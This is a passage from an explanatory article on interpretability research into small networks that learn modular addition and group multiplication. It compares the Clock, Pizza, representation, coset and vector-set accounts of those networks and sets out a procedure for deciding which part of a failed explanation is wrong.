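| $\cos(2\pi(a+b-c)/5)$ | −0.81 | 0.31 | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 |

With 113 numbers, a single frequency would give the closest wrong answers a score of 0.998. The network therefore adds the scores from several frequencies, which peak together only at the right answer.

Five cosines of this form accounted for 95% of the variance in the network's scores. The team also replaced or removed parts of the computation and measured the loss, which was originally about $2.4\times10^{-7}$:

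| Change | Loss |
|---|---|
| Replace 433 neurons with simple formulas, each using one frequency | 3% higher |
| Keep only the key frequencies in the final scores | 70% lower |
| Keep only the ten directions that the output weights read for those frequencies | 50% lower |
| Remove those ten directions | 5.27, worse than guessing |

The description also helped the team follow training. The mechanism formed gradually between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes, while performance on new pairs hardly changed. But Barez and colleagues note that researchers usually derive measures of such progress from the finished network and then apply them to earlier versions, so the measures are more useful for explaining grokking than for predicting it.

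### A second algorithm on the same circles

A description that fits one network may not fit a similar one. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained two kinds of one-layer transformer to add modulo 59. One used ordinary attention, and the other used attention that always weighted both numbers equally. Both represented the numbers as points on circles, so Fourier analysis found the same kind of parts in each.

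Only the network with ordinary attention used the algorithm that Nanda and colleagues had described, which Zhong and colleagues call the Clock. The other network averaged the two points on each circle and worked out the answer from the direction of their midpoint. The team named this algorithm the Pizza, because the midpoints for each answer lie in a pair of opposite slices. The two algorithms give these scores:

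$$\text{Clock: } \cos(w_k(a+b-c)) \qquad \text{Pizza: } \left|\cos\frac{w_k(a-b)}{2}\right|\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$$

The extra factor is close to zero when the two numbers are nearly opposite each other, because their midpoint is then near the centre of the circle and has no clear direction. On most inputs, both formulas give the right answer the highest score, so accuracy alone can't distinguish them well. The size of the score can. Modulo 5, there are three pairs with a sum of 2:

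| Pair | Clock score for the right answer | Pizza score for the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 and 4 | 1 | 0.81 |
| 0 and 2 | 1 | 0.31 |

When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle in the constant-attention network, the Pizza formula explained 99% of the variance in its scores and the Clock formula explained 75%. A researcher who knew only the Clock might have accepted 75% as a good fit with some noise.

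The team also measured how sensitive each score was to each of the two embeddings. The two sensitivities had an average cosine similarity of 0.99 in the Pizza network and 0.33 in the Clock network. This difference makes sense because the Clock multiplies its inputs, so the effect of each depends on the value of the other.

The Pizza network got 33% of sums right with one circle and 91% with three, because numbers that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another. Some other networks learned neither algorithm.

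### How the MLP layer computes the products

Nanda and colleagues showed that the MLP layer's outputs match trigonometric formulas. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) points out that they didn't show how neurons that only add and apply a ReLU could compute those formulas. It also criticises Zhong and colleagues' account of the MLP layer for listing the result for every input, which leaves the explanation no shorter than the layer itself.

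Its own explanation is that the neurons approximate an integral. Suppose each neuron has a phase $\phi$, receives $\cos(w_ka+\phi)+\cos(w_kb+\phi)$ and contributes to answer $c$ with weight $\cos(w_kc+2\phi)$. Following the version in Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, the sum over all phases is

$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi}\cos(w_kc+2\phi)\,\mathrm{ReLU}\big[\cos(w_ka+\phi)+\cos(w_kb+\phi)\big]\,d\phi \;\propto\; \left|\cos\frac{w_k(a-b)}{2}\right|\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$$

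The ReLU can be split into two parts, $\mathrm{ReLU}(u) = u/2 + |u|/2$. In the integral over the full range of phases, the $u/2$ part cancels out and the $|u|/2$ part gives the Pizza formula. A network with enough neurons at different phases can approximate this integral without any neuron multiplying its inputs.

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that the Clock and the Pizza are versions of a single, more abstract algorithm. It resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, by which the remainders after dividing by 3 and by 5 are enough to identify any number from 0 to 14. In a Pizza network for addition modulo 59, one group of neurons responds similarly to numbers about 4 apart. Other groups have different spacings, and all the groups together single out one answer. Clock neurons follow the same pattern, so whether the two algorithms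 count as rivals depends on how much detail the explanation needs.

### Two accounts of group multiplication

A group is a set with an associative operation that combines any two elements into an element of the set. It has an identity element, which changes nothing it is combined with, and every element has an inverse. The integers modulo 113 form a group under addition. The 120 ways of rearranging five objects also form a group, called $S_5$, in which the result of combining two rearrangements can depend on their order.

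Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that networks multiply group elements by means of representations. A representation $\rho$ assigns each element a matrix, so that multiplying two matrices corresponds to combining their elements. On this account, the network looks up the matrices for $a$ and $b$, multiplies them, and gives each answer $c$ the score

$$\mathrm{tr}\big(\rho(a)\,\rho(b)\,\rho(c^{-1})\big)$$

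where $c^{-1}$ is the inverse of $c$ and tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The score is highest when $c = ab$. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations and the score becomes $2\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$, so the Clock formula is a special case.

In a network with 128 neurons that had learned $S_5$, two representations accounted for 85% of the variance in the scores. The embeddings could have used 120 independent directions but used only 17, exactly the number the two representations require. Removing the product of the larger representation's matrices from the neurons' activations raised the loss from about $2\times10^{-6}$ to 7.55. Results were similar for seven groups.

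Some results fit less well. Among the neurons for the larger representation, the product accounted for only 11% of the variance in activation, and another 12% matched neither the product nor the inputs. Removing this 12% did no harm, so the team suggested it was a by-product of multiplying with a ReLU. They also could not explain why networks learned one four-dimensional representation much more often than another of the same size.

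In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) studied the same kind of network and came to a different conclusion. Their account uses subgroups, which are smaller groups within a group, and cosets, which are shifted copies of a subgroup. For example, the rearrangements of five objects that leave object 1 in place form a subgroup, and those that move object 1 to position 2 form a coset.

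They found that a neuron's input from each element was nearly constant within cosets. In a typical neuron, the inputs from the two elements cancel when, and only when, the combined rearrangement puts a particular object in a particular place, so if the neuron is active, the object is not in that place. With neurons for all 25 combinations of object and place, the network can identify the rearrangement.

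In 126 of 128 networks, removing the neurons that didn't follow this pattern left accuracy unchanged. Stander and colleagues found no sign that the networks multiplied matrices, except for a one-dimensional representation whose "matrices" are +1 and −1. They argued that scores based on shared cosets would also correlate with representations, so most of the earlier evidence fit their account too.

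### What both accounts left out

Wu and colleagues concluded that both teams had correctly described individual neurons but had not explained how the neurons combine. They found that each representation acts on a small set of vectors by swapping them around. For $S_5$, the simplest such set has five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions. If $x$ and $y$ are the inputs, the network gives each answer $z$ the score

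$$-\sum_{b,\,b'} \big(b^\top \rho(x^{-1}zy^{-1})\,b'\big)\;\mathrm{ReLU}\big[a^\top(b-b')\big]$$

Here $b$ and $b'$ each run over the five vectors, $a$ is a fixed vector, and each of the 25 pairs $(b, b')$ needs at least one neuron.

If $z$ is the right answer, $x^{-1}zy^{-1}$ is the identity and leaves every $b'$ unchanged. Pairs with $b = b'$ add nothing, because the ReLU term is zero. If the vectors have length 1, any two different ones have a dot product of −0.25, so the minus sign makes all the other contributions positive or zero. A wrong answer moves some $b'$ onto a different vector $b$, so the dot product for that pair is 1, which lowers the score.

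The new account also explains why one of the two four-dimensional representations is more common than the other. The smallest set of vectors for the more common one has 5 members and needs 25 neurons, while the smallest set for the other has 10 and needs 100.

To compare the accounts, Wu and colleagues used the compact-proof approach to turn them into proofs of a minimum accuracy. They trained 100 networks on $S_5$, built an idealised version of each according to the explanation, and counted the inputs on which the idealised version was right by a margin too large for the remaining error to overturn.

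| Basis of the proof | Average guaranteed accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Checking every input | 100% | 2.20 seconds |
| Sets of vectors | 50.4% | 0.75 seconds |
| Cosets | 0% | Not reported |

They could not get a useful guarantee from the representation account either, because it doesn't specify what the ReLU step computes. Their own account saved time, though the 0.75 seconds don't include the time spent finding each network's vectors.

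The guarantee averaged 50.4% across the 100 networks, but it was near 100% for about half of them and zero for the rest. Inspection showed that 45 networks did not fit the explanation, because the vector $a$ varied between neurons in some and some of the pairs were missing in others. The guarantee averaged 91.7% for the other 55. The neurons in all 100 networks had the properties that the two earlier teams had reported, so those properties could not distinguish the networks that fit the new explanation.

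### Tests that a false explanation also passes

Stander and colleagues had also tested the coset account with interventions on their networks. Wu and colleagues repeated these on networks that add modulo 53. Because 53 is prime, this group has no subgroups apart from itself and the identity alone, so the coset account can't apply. The results still went in the same direction:

| Intervention | $S_5$ | Addition modulo 53 |
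|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% accuracy | 99.55% accuracy |
| Swap the embeddings of the two inputs | 1% | 4% |
| Reverse the sign of one embedding | 0% | 0% |
| Reverse both signs | 100% | 99.69% |
| Add noise with an average of +1 | 88% | 50% |
| Add noise with an average of −1 | 98% | 83% |
| Replace the ReLU with an absolute value | Lower loss | Lower loss |

The last result also follows from the formulas for modular addition and for sets of vectors, although Stander and colleagues had considered it especially hard to explain without cosets. In both formulas, the $u/2$ part of the ReLU cancels and only the absolute value matters, so replacing the ReLU with an absolute value roughly doubles the useful signal.

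### Multiplication and the choice of parts

Modular multiplication shows how the choice of parts can hide a mechanism. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) cites a 2024 study in which networks trained on this task seemed to use all frequencies, with none of the sparse structure found in addition. The new paper uses different waves, based on the fact that multiplication becomes addition when numbers are written as powers. Modulo 5, the powers of 2 give:

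| Number | 1 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponent of 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Two numbers can be multiplied modulo 5 by writing them as powers of 2 and adding the exponents. For 3 and 4, the exponents are 3 and 2, which add to 5, or 1 modulo 4. The answer is 2¹, or 2, which is the remainder when 12 is divided by 5. A network could run a clock over these exponents. If a researcher analysed that network with the numbers in their usual order, a single wave over the exponents would appear as many frequencies.

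When the modulus is not prime, some nonzero numbers have no inverse, so multiplication doesn't form a group even when zero is excluded. *Multiplication Beyond Groups* (2026) divides the inputs into classes and uses different waves and inverses within each. For certain moduli, these waves and inverses accounted for a substantial fraction of the network's scores.

Other recent work looks for general principles. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) treats modular addition and exclusive-or as cases of one kind of task and studies mathematically how networks learn spectral features for it. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) says that researchers have seldom compared these networks' representations systematically, and proposes statistical and topological tools for doing so.

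### What a failed test refutes

A prediction depends on the parts $P$, their descriptions $D$ and the assumptions of the test $T$. If the three together imply a result $R$, and $R$ does not occur, then

$$\neg R \;\Rightarrow\; \neg P \ \text{ or }\ \neg D \ \text{ or }\ \neg T$$

At least one of them is wrong, but the failed test doesn't show which. In the group-operation research, it took further evidence to narrow this down:

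| Problem | Most likely fault | What revealed it |
|---|---|---|
| The Clock formula fits the constant-attention network poorly | Description | Comparing pairs with the same sum but different scores |
| Representations and cosets both seem to fit $S_5$ | Description of how neurons combine | Trying to prove a minimum accuracy |
| Interventions seem to confirm cosets | Validation | Repeating them where cosets are impossible |
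| Multiplication seems to use every frequency | Decomposition | Reordering numbers by exponent |

The dispute over $S_5$ could also count as a failure of decomposition. Single neurons have accurate descriptions, but the simplest account of how the network finds the answer involves a whole set of neurons, with at least one for each pair of vectors. A researcher could keep the neurons as parts and describe how they combine, or treat each set as a part. Either change would correct the explanation, so there may be no single answer to which stage failed.

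The coset account's guarantee of 0% is also ambiguous. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their proof may have made unnecessarily pessimistic assumptions wherever the account was vague.

### A procedure for finding the fault

These cases suggest changing one stage at a time while keeping the other two fixed:

1. **Change the network under test.** Keep the parts and descriptions, and run the same test on a network for which the description must be false. If that network passes too, the test can't support the description. It makes sense to start here, because conclusions about the other stages depend on the test.
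2. **Change the description.** Keep the parts and the test, write down at least one rival description, and look for inputs on which their predictions differ. Pairs with the same sum served this purpose for the Clock and the Pizza.
3. **Change the parts.** If every short description fails a sound test, try another decomposition. New parts need new descriptions, so the researcher has to keep the method of writing and scoring descriptions fixed instead. Otherwise an improvement could come from longer or more careful descriptions.
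4. **Measure what remains unexplained.** Check whether the errors follow a pattern. The Clock formula's errors in the Pizza network depended on $a-b$, which noise would not do.

Researchers can underestimate what remains unexplained if they measure only variance or loss. Chughtai and colleagues could remove the unexplained part of the neurons' activity without harming the network, but their account still did not explain how the neurons computed the product. It therefore helps to check which other weights would fit the description. Many choices of weights would cancel out on the right coset, for example, but some would produce a network that often makes mistakes on other inputs. Attempting a proof reveals this problem because a proof has to cover the worst case the description allows.

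### Why this is harder in language models

Stander and colleagues list several advantages they had over researchers who study real-world models: a small network, every possible input, a mathematical basis suited to the task, exact answers and a well-developed theory. They still found the project difficult, and their conclusions were incomplete.

$S_5$ has only 14,400 pairs of inputs, so a researcher can find every case where two descriptions disagree. A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has 2.5 billion possible inputs of just two tokens, so researchers have to search for informative cases and may miss the ones that would refute a description. Wu and colleagues checked a proof's guarantee against the exact accuracy in about two seconds, which researchers can't do for a language model.

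Choosing the parts is also harder for behaviours such as refusing a harmful request or continuing a story. Group theory supplies a short list of representations and subgroups to try, but there is no comparable list for these behaviours. Repeated failures could therefore mean either that the candidates don't include the right parts or that the network has no simple parts for that behaviour.

Researchers can still use control networks to study language models, but these controls are usually less decisive. A network for addition modulo 53 can't use cosets because 53 is prime, whereas comparing a language model with an untrained copy can't rule out another mechanism that the model learned in training. Nanda and colleagues also warn that their analysis took a lot of manual work and that larger models use more and larger circuits. They think researchers will need to automate such analysis for it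 to work at that scale.
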